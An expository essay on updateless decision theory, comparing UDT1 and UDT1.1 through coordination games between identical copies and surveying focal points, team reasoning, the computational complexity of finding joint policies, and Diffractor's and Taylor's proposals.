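Slepnev had said that his rule solves the number game if the players have some way to break ties, and Demski asked whether that wasn't basically UDT1.1. Slepnev replied that every decision theory needs a tie-breaking rule, including ordinary expected utility theory. He gave the example of the variant in which both copies prefer one of the two good outcomes, as when "A on 1, B on 2" pays $12 and the reverse pays $10. There is no tie in this variant, but a UDT1 agent that relies on proofs still fails.

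This variant doesn't separate the two views, though. It still has three equilibria, which pay $12, $10 and about $5.45, so one could equally say that UDT1.1 selects the best of them. The result also depends on how the agent reasons. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 will pick A with probability *q*, it picks A when $12 × (1 − *q*) is more than $10 × *q*, or when *q* is below 6/11. Copy 2 picks B when its probability *p* that copy 1 picks A is above 5/11. If both copies assign the same probability to the other picking A, they get the $12 when that probability is between 5/11 and 6/11 (about 0.45 and 0.55). If it is 0.6, both pick B and get nothing.

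The range widens as the preferred outcome becomes more valuable. If it paid $100 and the reverse still paid $10, any shared belief between about 0.09 and 0.91 would work. When the payments are equal, the range shrinks to one half, where both copies are indifferent. So removing the tie makes the game easier for copies that reason with probabilities, and more so when the difference in payments is larger, but it makes no difference to copies that reason with proofs.

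Slepnev then described two games to distinguish selecting an equilibrium from reaching one. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each has two buttons, marked 1 and 2.

In the $100/$200 game, two copies each win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.

This game has a good equilibrium, a bad one, and a mixed one in which each player presses button 1 two thirds of the time and expects about $67. The players therefore have to select an equilibrium. Slepnev argued that UDT1 can do this on its own. Alice and Bob have the same observation, so a UDT1 agent can prove that the utility is 200 if all its instances with this observation press button 2, and 100 if they all press button 1. It therefore presses button 2.

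Demski accepted that UDT1 might well win this game, but only because it assumes a suitable correlation between Alice's act and Bob's. He wanted a mechanism that would systematically lead an agent to believe in such correlations, and he suspected that a good guarantee would need UDT1.1. Without such a correlation, Alice and Bob could each settle for button 1 because they expect the other to be cautious, as the agent in the earlier coin game settled for $10 instead of $20.

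Slepnev has the stronger argument for exact copies with exactly the same observation. Both rooms run the same function on the same input, and an agent that knows this can't consistently treat the other's button as fixed while it varies its own. But Demski's worry applies again as soon as the observations differ, even in something as trivial as the name on the door. The payoffs in the coin game are the same except that they are a tenth of the size, but one player sees heads and the other tails, which is enough to stop UDT1 from proving that the two choices match.

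In the instruction game, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button each should press, and the two buttons may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they get nothing.

| | Bob obeys | Bob disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice obeys** | $500 each | $100 each |
| **Alice disobeys** | $100 each | $0 each |

Alice does better to obey whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so there is nothing to select. The best plan does depend on the input, though, because a player who obeys presses 1 on hearing "1" and 2 on hearing "2". Suppose the experimenter tosses a separate fair coin for each instruction. The four maps then have these values:

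| Map | Expected payment to each |
|---|---|
| **Press the button you are told to press** | $500 |
| **Always press 1** | $175 |
| **Always press 2** | $175 |
| **Press the other button** | $0 |

A player who always presses 1 obeys half the time. If both players do this, both obey with probability ¼ and exactly one obeys with probability ½, so the expected payoff is ¼ × $500 + ½ × $100 = $175.

UDT1.1 finds the first map immediately. A UDT1 agent that hears "1" looks for a proof that if everyone who hears "1" complies, the utility is 500. Such a proof is hard to find, because the other player may have heard "2" and the supposition covers only players who hear "1". Slepnev concluded that this game has one equilibrium and needs UDT1.1, while the $100/$200 game has several equilibria and doesn't need it.

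Demski was puzzled by this example. He said it is better to obey unless you think that your obeying makes the other copy less likely to obey. Even that belief isn't enough to justify disobeying. Let *s* be the probability that the other copy obeys if you obey, and *t* the probability that it obeys if you don't. Obeying is worth $100 + $400 × *s*, and disobeying is worth $100 × *t*. Disobeying is never worth more, since *t* is at most 1. The two are equal only if you are certain that the other copy will do the opposite of whatever you do, and then each is worth $100. So a UDT1 agent that uses probabilities doesn't need to know anything about its copy to obey, and the instruction game is the easiest of the four.

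Slepnev then saw that he and Demski were talking about different versions of the theories. Demski was thinking of agents that use a mathematical intuition function. Slepnev preferred agents that act on proofs, because he wanted to separate what was known about the theories from what people hoped they would do in a vaguer setting. He granted that with mathematical intuition the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might become less clear. UDT1 might solve problems that it couldn't solve before, but the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

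| Game | Payments in equilibrium | UDT1 with proofs | UDT1 with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number game** | $10, $10, $5 | Finds no useful proof | Wins if *p* and *q* lie on opposite sides of ½ |
| **Variant that pays $12 or $10** | $12, $10, $5.45 | Finds no useful proof | Earns $12 if *p* is above 5/11 and *q* below 6/11 |
| **$100/$200 game** | $200, $100, $67 | Presses button 2 | Presses button 2 if it expects its copy to match it |
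| **Instruction game** | $500 | Finds no useful proof | Obeys whatever it believes |

An agent that relies on proofs fails in the three games where the players may have different inputs, however many equilibria there are. This fits Slepnev's account. An agent that relies on probabilities has trouble in the games with several equilibria, where the wrong belief can lead to a poor equilibrium or to none. Demski's account fits this agent better, but not completely. In the number game, two copies that share a belief can both pick B, which is not an equilibrium of any kind. The copies would have to predict each other correctly before UDT1.1 had any equilibria to select among.

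Dai's texts support both readings. He defined UDT1 with an intuition function that returns probabilities. But when he explained why UDT1 fails the number game, he asked what S(1) = A *implies* about S(2), which is closer to a question about proofs.

The proof-based agent's failure in the instruction game also depends on the kind of proof it accepts. Slepnev's agent looks for proofs that a choice yields a particular utility. An agent that looked for guaranteed minimums could easily prove that obeying earns at least $100 and disobeying earns at most $100, so it would obey. Looking for minimums wouldn't help in the number game or its $12 variant, where the guaranteed minimum is $0 for both letters.

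### Where the beliefs come from

Demski suggested giving agents the right beliefs about one another through a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Agents that maximise expected utility with the oracle's probabilities play a Nash equilibrium, because each of them has accurate beliefs about the rest. A *cooperative* oracle would also pick a good equilibrium, close to one that no other equilibrium improves on for everybody. Demski thought this would select among equilibria as UDT1.1 does, and would extend to agents with different utility functions.

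In the number game, such an oracle could tell copy 1 that copy 2 will pick B, and tell copy 2 that copy 1 will pick A. Each copy would then choose its own output separately and earn $10. McAllister wrote the same beliefs into the winning intuition function by hand. The oracle still has to pick one of two equally good equilibria, so it needs the tie-breaking rule instead of the agents.

Slepnev was once excited about reflective oracles, but he lost interest when he realised that, to get players past mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oracle needs "a will of its own" that pulls them toward better outcomes. He came to see it as another solution imposed from the top down. He expected attempts to solve game theory in general to produce many solutions and no single best one, so he preferred to identify the problems that decision theory can handle.

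Demski has continued to treat equilibrium selection as an open problem. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he asks how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. He notes that in most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn by playing the game repeatedly, either in reality or in their imagination. The copies in Dai's game play once, so they could only imagine the repetitions. If they start with the same belief about each other, they never settle, like the FDT agent reflecting on its own prior.

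### Focal points

Economists had studied games like this for decades before Dai wrote about copies. Thomas Schelling made them famous with *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, two strangers must meet in New York City but haven't agreed on a place and can't communicate. Every place and time is an equilibrium, since each stranger wants to be wherever the other is. When Schelling asked a group of students what they would do, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal.

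In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling said he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. The exercise led to the idea of a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out, so that each player expects the others to expect it. "A on 1, B on 2" is a focal point of the number game for most people, which is why the readers who answered Dai's post found the game so easy.

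A focal point depends on how the players describe their options. The economist Janssen distinguishes two approaches to focal points. The evolutive approach looks at how players adapt their behaviour over time, and the eductive approach looks at how they can use asymmetries in the descriptions of their strategies. Only the eductive approach applies to copies that play once.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) define a focal point as a set of strategies that respects the symmetries of the game as the players see it, and that the players pick by a "meta-norm", a general rule that isn't specific to that game. If the copies see the numbers 1 and 2 as interchangeable, the symmetry requires them to play alike, and the only equilibrium that qualifies is the one where each copy flips a fair coin. Suppose instead that they see two ordered lists and regard the game as unchanged only if both lists are reversed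 together. Reversing both lists leaves "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" unchanged, so both $10 equilibria qualify, and a rule such as "pair the first with the first" can decide between them.

Dai's rule of taking the first good map on the list is a meta-norm of this kind. It requires a shared order, which the copies have exactly and people have only approximately, through culture and habit.

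### Team reasoning

Focal points explain how players choose between equally good equilibria, but games with a unique best equilibrium are also puzzling. The economist Michael Bacharach posed the puzzle with an example from his 2006 book, quoted in the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* You and another person each click on A or B. If you both click on A, you each get £100. If you both click on B, you each get £1. Otherwise, you get nothing. It seems obvious that both should click on A.

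Gold's survey for the *Routledge Handbook on Collective Intentionality* calls a game of this form Hi-Lo and explains why standard game theory can't recommend the obvious choice. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. A player who maximises her own payoff should click on A if she expects the other player to click on A, and on B if she expects B. His choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her. In Bacharach's version, A is better for her if the chance that he clicks on A is even slightly more than 1 in 101, but nothing in the theory rules out the belief that he will click on B. Slepnev's $100/$200 game is also a Hi-Lo game, which is why it requires players to select an equilibrium.

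Robert Sugden and Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning to deal with such games. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach's definition, by which someone reasons as a member of a team if she "works out the best possible feasible combination of actions" for all its members and then does her part. This is very close to UDT1.1. A combination of actions is a map from players to actions, and in the number game, where each copy's number identifies it, this is the same as a map from inputs to outputs. Doing one's part corresponds to returning f∗(X).

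Bacharach's definition doesn't solve the number game by itself. Two combinations are tied for best, and a member who works this out still doesn't know which one to do her part in. The team also needs a focal point, just as UDT1.1 needs a tie-breaking rule.

The two theories differ more in why a player should do her part. A UDT1.1 agent supposes that her procedure carries out the map she chooses wherever it runs, so the other copy's part follows from her own choice. Team reasoning doesn't require this link. In Sugden's view, a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. *The logic of team reasoning* (Sugden 2003) shows how individuals can each endorse a principle that tells them to act as team members on condition that they are assured that the others endorse it too. Sugden argues that they can have this assurance even if nobody is obliged to reason as a team.

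Sugden's condition answers the objection to Slepnev's rule by making the disputed assumption part of the principle. A person in Psy-Kosh's problem who has assurance that the other nine endorse the principle says nay. If she has good evidence that they will all say yea, the principle no longer requires her to act as a team member, and she can say yea. A copy in the number game has this assurance from the start, because it knows that the other copy runs the same code and will endorse the same principle.

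## When separate choices are enough, and what searching all maps costs

UDT1.1 and team reasoning both require a player to find the best combination of actions before she does her part in it. In the number game she has four maps to compare. With *k* possible outputs for each of *n* inputs there are *k*ⁿ maps, since each added input multiplies the number by *k*. Ten inputs and two outputs give 1,024 maps, and a hundred inputs give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. An agent that chooses an output only for the input it has received compares *k* options, so it would help to know when this method does as well as searching all the maps.

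### The cost of a full search

In *UDT1.01*, a series of forum posts, Diffractor (2024), the pseudonym of Alex Appel, tried to turn updateless decision theory into something a computer could run. His agent plays for *n* steps. At each step it makes one of a fixed set of observations and takes one of a fixed set of actions. A history is the string of observations so far, and a policy assigns an action to every history, so histories are the inputs here. The environment fixes the probability of each next observation. That probability can depend on the agent's whole policy because something in the environment may predict what the agent would do in other histories.

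With two observations and two actions, the numbers grow like this:

| Steps | Histories at which the agent acts | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. A program that evaluates every policy therefore takes double-exponential time.

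Diffractor also argues that no general shortcut exists. For any policy, someone could construct an environment that gives a good outcome if the agent follows exactly that policy and a terrible one if it deviates anywhere. An agent that can learn only by trying policies would have to try half of them on average to find the right one. He thinks earlier research on UDT stalled at about this point.

The argument is sound for an agent that learns about its environment only by testing policies. It is weaker for an agent that has a description of the environment, since the description might state which policy is rewarded. But a description of an arbitrary environment has to list probabilities for every policy separately, so reading it takes about as long as searching through the policies. The number game is a small example, with four maps and four cells in its payment table. Emmons, Oesterheld and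 colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, point out more generally that the time needed to find a team's best joint plan is proportional to the size of its payoff table.

The computation needed to search all the maps is more of a problem when a game's rules fit on a page but its maps do not.

### Games with short rules

Suppose Omega publishes a list of pairs of numbers. It draws one pair, randomly assigns one number to each copy, and pays each copy $10 if they pick different letters. Dai's game is the case where the list contains only the pair (1, 2). With a hundred numbers and a few hundred pairs, the list is still short, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ maps from numbers to letters.

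If some map wins on every pair, the copies can find it quickly. They give one number A, so every number paired with it must have B, every number paired with those must have A, and so on. Either each number reached this way needs only one letter, or some number needs both, in which case no map wins on every pair.

The method fails with three letters. Ruling out one letter for a number leaves two, so the copies have to guess, and they may not discover a wrong guess until much later. The problem is then the same as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ, which is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

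Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found the same boundary in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, which asks whether two distant agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if each agent has two possible decisions, but NP-complete if one of them has three or more. In *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) found that with three or more agents it is NP-complete even when each has only two decisions.

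These results are about finding a map that always succeeds, but UDT1.1 has to find the best map even when none is perfect. On the list (1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3), no assignment of two letters separates every pair, and the best maps win on two pairs out of three. Even with two letters, finding the best map for an arbitrary list is a standard problem called maximum cut, which is as hard as the NP-complete problems. So a slight extension of Dai's game makes a full search impractical in the worst case.

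Games that go on for several steps are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2002) studies the problem of controlling agents that share an objective but act on separate observations. Even with two agents and a fixed number of steps, this problem is hard for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). Some problems in that class provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so this one can't be either. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), solving such problems may take double-exponential time in practice, as in Diffractor's search.

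Computing a joint policy within a fixed small distance of the best one is also NEXP-complete, according to *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), so accepting a nearly best plan doesn't remove the difficulty. For two agents whose pooled observations reveal the whole state, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if neither agent's moves affect what happens to the other or what the other sees. If the agents also have a single goal and every step carries the same penalty, they can solve it in polynomial time.

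### What neither copy can improve alone

A search for a good map takes less computation if it improves one output at a time, holding the others fixed, and stops when no single change helps. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* describes a version in which agents take turns improving their own policies. This process always ends at a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best joint policy.

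The number game shows how large the gap can be. Let *x* be the probability that copy 1 picks A and *y* the probability that copy 2 does. If they choose independently, the chance that they succeed is

*x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*).

When both copies toss fair coins (*x* = *y* = ½), they are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its own probability, but each expects only $5 of the possible $10.

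If *x* = ½ + *s* and *y* = ½ + *t*, the chance of success is ½ − 2*st*. If only one copy moves away from ½, *s* or *t* is still zero and the chance stays at ½. The chance rises if the copies move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction, so *x* = *y* = ½ is a saddle point. With *s* = 0.1 and *t* = −0.1 the chance is 0.52, and with *s* = ½ and *t* = −½ it is 1.

Copies that take turns can easily escape a saddle. Once copy 1 leans slightly towards A, copy 2 does best to pick B for certain, and they win. But in the coin game, where two players must agree on $10 or $20, they will stay at $10 if they both choose it, even if they take turns, because either would get nothing by changing alone.

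### Teams with concave payoffs

For some payoffs, a plan that nobody can improve alone is always the best plan. The standard theorem comes from the economist Roy Radner's work on teams, whose members share a payoff but have different information. It applies when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' actions. A function is concave if its value midway between two points is never less than the average of its values at those points, so its graph has no valleys or saddles.

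The reasoning takes three steps:

1. On a smooth surface, the slope in any joint direction is the sum of the slopes due to each member's own change.
2. If no member can gain alone, none of those separate slopes goes uphill, so no joint direction does either.
3. A concave surface with no uphill direction at a point has its highest value there.

By the theorem, if no member can improve the payoff by changing only their own choice, the team's choices are the best possible. This inference fails in the number game. The theorem requires the payoff to be smooth as well as concave. For example, suppose two people lift a table and the payoff is the height of its lower end. This payoff is concave but not smooth. When both ends are on the floor, neither person can raise the payoff by lifting alone, although they could by lifting together.

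Suppose two copies estimate a quantity whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each gets a reading with independent error, also of variance 1, and outputs a number. Their loss is the squared difference between the sum of their outputs and the quantity. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Radner showed at least one best policy is linear when uncertainty follows a bell curve and losses are squared, so each copy can multiply its reading by a fixed fraction *k*.

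A copy that expects the other to use *k* does best to use ½ − *k*/2. If both start by expecting ½, the next values are ¼, 3/8 and 5/16, and they converge to ⅓, the only value that is the best response to itself. FDT agents with equal beliefs about the two numbers, by contrast, went back and forth for ever. Although there are infinitely many possible readings, and so infinitely many maps, the copies find a best one by solving the single equation *k* = ½ − *k*/2.

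This doesn't help much when the outputs are separate options such as A and B. We could treat the probabilities *x* and *y* as the actions, but then the payoff contains products like *st*, which curve up in one direction whenever they curve down in another. If each input arises only once, the payoff is concave in these probabilities only if it is a sum with one term for each input, as when Omega pays $5 for every copy that picks A. The copies can then choose separately because their choices don't interact.

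### Optimal and symmetric strategies

Taylor's result, that every globally optimal policy is also locally optimal, goes in the opposite direction from Radner's. An agent can use it to rule out policies that are not locally optimal, but not to find the best of those that remain. Taylor wrote *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* partly in the hope that a better picture of how a UDT agent acts would lead to a polynomial-time algorithm in some cases.

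A variant of the absent-minded driver shows how weak the test of changing one choice at a time can be. The driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both, and the exits look the same to him. If he drives on with probability *c* each time, he expects 1 − *c* + 2*c*², so he gets 2 if he always drives on and 1 if he always leaves. If his policy is always to leave, he can be sure that he is at the first exit, because he never gets any further. Driving on just this once would mean leaving at the second exit and getting 0, so he has no reason to change.

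UDT1 doesn't get stuck here. The driver receives the same input at both exits, so supposing that the procedure returns "drive on" means supposing that the driver passes both. The causal theorist therefore gets stuck in more cases than UDT1, which gets stuck only when the best output for one input depends on the outputs for others.

Emmons and colleagues study teams whose members are interchangeable and all use the same strategy. One of their examples is nearly the same as the number game. Two self-driving taxis can each take one group home or take another group to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If they must share a strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average.

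Their first theorem is that a shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no small shared change improves it. Suppose one member could gain by switching alone to some action, and every interchangeable member shifts a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the shared change would improve the strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

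The conclusion is weaker than Radner's, because an equilibrium need not be the best plan, as the taxis' coin tosses show. An equilibrium need not even be the best shared strategy. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared strategy. The same is true of UDT1.1 copies that toss private coins to choose between two equally good maps.

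Emmons and colleagues then ask whether members could do better by making small changes that differ from one member to the next. Except in some degenerate games, members can do so if and only if the best shared strategy involves random choice. To see how often it does, the researchers generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were drawn at random, the best shared strategy they found used random choice in 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on the number of players and actions.

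Dai's copies avoid the taxis' problem because they receive different numbers, so they can share the map "A on 1, B on 2" without choosing at random. Emmons and colleagues make the general point using a veil of ignorance. If every player is equally likely to end up in any situation, the players are interchangeable when they choose their plans, even if their situations will later differ.

Sometimes using the inputs gains very little. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They receive 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots cannot tell themselves apart, they can get the larger reward at most about 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose *a*. If they have serial numbers, robot 1 can choose *b* and the others *c*, but they gain only the small difference between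 the rewards.

### Local affineness

Since a general search is hopeless, Diffractor restricts attention to environments in which an agent can judge the effect of its action in one history without knowing what it does in the others. He requires the probability of each next observation to be an affine function of the policy, that is, a constant plus a separate contribution from each action probability. He calls such an environment locally affine.

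Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition. If the agent pays on heads with probability *x* and Omega predicts perfectly, the probability of receiving the $10,000 after tails is also *x*, whatever the agent would do on other inputs. By considering only one input, an agent can therefore work out that it should pay.

The number game doesn't satisfy it. The probability of being paid changes with *x* at a rate of 1 − 2*y*, so the effect of copy 1's choice depends on copy 2's.

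Affine environments are much shorter to describe than general ones. Diffractor estimates that a general environment with ten steps, two observations and two actions takes a number of entries with more than 300 digits. A locally affine one takes about four million entries, because it includes only how each history affects each other history, not the effects of combinations of histories.

### Influence measures

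In a locally affine environment with two actions and two observations, the effect of the action in history *b′* on what follows history *b* is a single number. If it is 0.03, changing the action in *b′* from one option to the other raises the probability of one particular observation after *b* by three percentage points, while −0.03 means the same change lowers it by three points. Diffractor calls the absolute values of these numbers the influence measure of *b*.

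Diffractor uses it to study a common worry about updateless agents, that they will be bound forever by the poor judgement they started with. An action in *b′* can improve the outcome in *b′* itself, and it can also change what happens at the start, through predictions of that action. As a rule of thumb, the agent acts mainly for the sake of *b′* when the prior probability of *b′* is larger than the action's influence on the start, and mainly for the sake of the start when it is smaller. For example, if *b′* had prior probability 0.001 but the action there shifts the probability of the opening observation by 0.03, the agent will act mainly for the sake of the start. Diffractor wants agents to be in that position less and less often over time.

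If the affine formula always yields valid probabilities, which he calls the strong version of the condition, the influences of all histories on any one spot add up to at most 1. The total influence is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities the agent can produce there by setting all its actions. That difference can't exceed 1 because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

This rules out the environment that rewards exactly one policy. If an agent follows the rewarded policy, a single deviation in any history loses the whole reward, so every history has influence 1 and the total influence equals the number of histories. A locally affine approximation to that environment exists only in the weaker version, which allows "probabilities" outside the range 0 to 1.

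### Climbing to a good map

Even strong local affineness doesn't guarantee that UDT1 chooses well, because the probabilities can be affine when the expected utility isn't. Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe 0.5, or fight a monster and get 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability *p* with which the agent chooses to fight. The expected utility is

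0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²,

which is highest at *p* = ¼, where it equals 9/16. Always playing safe yields 0.5 and always fighting yields 0.

The agent can still use its belief about its own *p* to calculate whether fighting slightly more often would help. Here the slope is 0.5 − 2*p*. The agent adjusts its estimate of its policy a little in the direction that helps, then repeats the calculation. Diffractor also proposes a cruder method, in which the agent calculates the slope once and chooses its action from the result. In the Surprise Game, it would fight if it believed *p* was below ¼ and play safe if it believed *p* was above ¼. He expects that an agent that learns well about its own behaviour would come to believe that *p* is very close to ¼ and would fight about a quarter of the time.

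The two methods can be compared on the number game, though Diffractor doesn't do this. Suppose the copies believe that the procedure picks A with probability 0.61 on input 1 and 0.60 on input 2. The slope is −0.20 for copy 1 and −0.22 for copy 2, so the cruder method has both pick B, and they get nothing. Under small steps, both probabilities fall at first, but the second falls faster, so the gap between them widens until one reaches 1 and the other 0, and the copies win. If the starting probabilities are exactly equal, both go to ½ and stay there, at the saddle.

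Changing the probabilities in small steps doesn't solve the coin game. If both players start with a 0.2 probability of choosing $20, each does better by lowering it, and they end up with $10.

So there is reasonable hope that the method will find a policy that no small change improves. Diffractor accepts this and says that he is leaving aside coordination between different histories. He is optimistic because a realistic agent has very many action probabilities to adjust, and gradient methods usually work well when there are many directions to move in. This is an analogy with machine learning, not a theorem, and it gives little reason for optimism in the number game, which has only two such probabilities. The work is also incomplete. According to the series index, the eighth post was to contain an algorithm, but at the end of 2025 the index listed only five posts.

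### Coordinating by random sampling

In a comment on the first of those posts, Taylor pointed to an earlier proposal of hers that lets players reach a nearly optimal joint plan even though each adjusts only its own action. It borrows from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a large set of possibilities by taking random steps and spending more time where the results are good.

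The players have the same utility function and play many practice rounds before the one that counts. They start with random actions. In each later round, a shared random number selects one player, and the rest repeat their last actions. The selected player draws a new action at random with probability *e*^(α(*m* − *U*)), and otherwise repeats its last one. *U* is the utility of the previous round, *m* is the lowest possible utility, and a larger α makes players less likely to abandon a good result. The selected player always draws again after the worst possible result and rarely does so after a good one.

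Taylor proved that in the long run the players play each combination of actions with probability proportional to *e*^(α*U*). By making α large enough, they can bring their expected utility as close to the best possible as they like.

In the number game with α = 0.5 per dollar, the long-run chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵), or 99.3 per cent, so each copy expects about $9.93. After a failure, the chosen copy has an even chance of drawing the other letter, so the copies need two rounds on average to reach a winning pair.

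With a high α, players take longer to leave a bad equilibrium. In the game that pays $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2, players with α = 0.05 per dollar are at the $200 result 99.3 per cent of the time in the long run. But if they begin at the $100 result, a chosen player draws again only once in about 150 rounds, half of those draws change nothing, and half of the changes lead back to $100, so they need about 600 rounds on average to reach $200. A commenter also said of the method in general that a high α means little exploration and a long wait.

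Taylor suggested that for players who meet only once, as Dai's copies do, the practice rounds could represent a series of similar one-shot games played by agents with increasing computing power, each able to simulate the earlier ones. If two copies simulate the process with the same random numbers, they reach the same final pair of letters, and each can output its own letter from that pair. The method then carries out UDT1.1's search without listing every map. If their random numbers are independent, the copies are in effect choosing between the two winning maps by private coin tosses again, and each can expect about $5.

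## What the copies must have in common

Copies that simulate the sampling with independent random numbers win Dai's game only half the time, because each chooses the joint plan using numbers that the other hasn't seen. The same question arises for anything else a copy learns, namely whether it can use the fact when it chooses the map or has to set it aside until it has chosen.

### Facts that both copies know

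Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin in front of both copies before it hands out the numbers. After heads, it pays each copy $10 if their letters differ, as usual, and after tails, it pays them the same amount if their letters match. Each input is now a coin result and a number, such as "heads, 1", so there are four inputs and 16 maps.

The copies don't have to compare all 16. Before the toss, a map is worth

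½ × (payment after heads) + ½ × (payment after tails).

The payment after heads depends only on the outputs for "heads, 1" and "heads, 2", and the payment after tails only on the other two outputs. Because the two payments share no outputs, the expected payment is highest when each is as high as possible. So the copies can look at the coin, ignore the inputs it rules out, and compare the four maps for the remaining two inputs. If Omega made one of ten equally likely announcements instead of tossing a coin, the copies would have 1,048,576 maps to compare before the announcement and still only four after it.

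Updating on a shared fact is therefore harmless when the payments under that fact depend only on choices made under it. A copy's own number does not meet this condition, because copy 1's payment still depends on the output for "2" after copy 1 has read the "1". If copy 1 then treats its own output as the only thing it can choose, it must again guess what the other copy will do.

In counterfactual mugging, a shared fact can also fail the condition, because the payment after one result of the coin toss depends on what the agent would do after the other. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the agent's decision as logically affecting both the universe where the coin landed heads and the one where it landed tails.

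One game can contain both difficulties. Let Omega toss the coin in front of the copies again. After heads, each copy loses $100 if their letters differ and nothing if they match. After tails, each copy receives $10,000 if Omega, a perfect predictor, foresees that their letters would have differed after heads. Before the toss, differing after heads is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 to each copy. Now let the coin land heads:

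| Agent | What each copy wants | What the copies do | Average for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates on the coin, then chooses a map** | Matching letters, to keep the $100 | Match | $0 |
| **UDT1, with the same belief in both copies** | Different letters | Match | $0 |
| **UDT1.1** | Different letters | Differ | $4,950 |

UDT1 fails here, as it does in Dai's game, because two copies with the same belief about each other pick the same letter. UDT1 is updateless, but it does not choose a whole input-output map, which is a separate ability.

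Two copies can both know a fact without it counting as shared. In a variant of the earlier game that pays for different letters after heads and matching letters after tails, Omega always tells copy 1 the result but tells copy 2 only nine times in ten, and both copies know this. If they treat the result as shared whenever they hear it, they might settle on "A on 1, B on 2" after heads and "A on both" after tails. Copy 1 then picks A either way, so copy 2 can only guess when it hears nothing, and the average payment is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50.

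Copies that choose one map for all five inputs can do better if copy 2 always picks B and copy 1 picks A after heads and B after tails. They earn $10 every time because copy 2 never needs to know how the coin landed. The copies that updated lost money because copy 1, on hearing the result, could not tell whether copy 2 had heard it. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The shortcut of updating first is safe for common knowledge, provided that the payments also meet the condition above.

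### Inputs nobody listed

UDT1.1 assumes that the agent can tell its input apart from everything else in its mind. In the *Functional Side Effects* discussion, the post's author pointed out that the player in Dai's story learns her number before she learns the rules. She has probably taken in the number by the time she finds out that she should have put it aside. He and McAllister therefore agreed to count only unprocessed information as input. McAllister preferred to say, though, that if processing a fact changes an agent's probabilities or utilities, a different agent has taken its place.

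A commenter mentioned a theory he had called UDT2, in which an agent's output is a program for it to turn into. A copy that had already absorbed its number could then turn into something that ignores it. Another participant recalled that Nesov had immediately answered that this is UDT1 with a restricted list of outputs. The answer seems right, because copy 1 would still have to work out what its choice of program implies about copy 2's choice, which is the gap Dai found. That participant therefore suggested a "UDT2.1" that would choose a map from inputs to programs.

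A deeper problem is that an agent can't list all its inputs in advance. Later in his series on UDT1.01, Diffractor defines an observation as any data that can affect what the agent does, and divides observations into two kinds. An agent can write down beforehand how it will respond to a *plannable* observation, such as the number 1 or a coin landing heads. An *unplanned* observation is one it hasn't written down a response to. The results of its own calculations, such as its estimate of a certain map's value, are usually unplanned.

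Adding these results to the table of inputs makes it larger, and filling in the larger table takes further calculations, whose results are again missing from it. An agent might stop this process by calculating for a while, freezing its beliefs and planning from there, but it still wouldn't have planned the calculations it made before the freeze.

Unplanned observations can separate two copies with identical code if their calculations involve chance. Suppose one winning map pays $12 and the other $10, either is equally likely to be the better one, and each copy makes its own estimate, which is right nine times in ten. If each follows its estimate, both take the $12 map with probability 0.81 and both take the $10 map with probability 0.01. Otherwise they get nothing. Each expects

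0.81 × $12 + 0.01 × $10 = $9.82.

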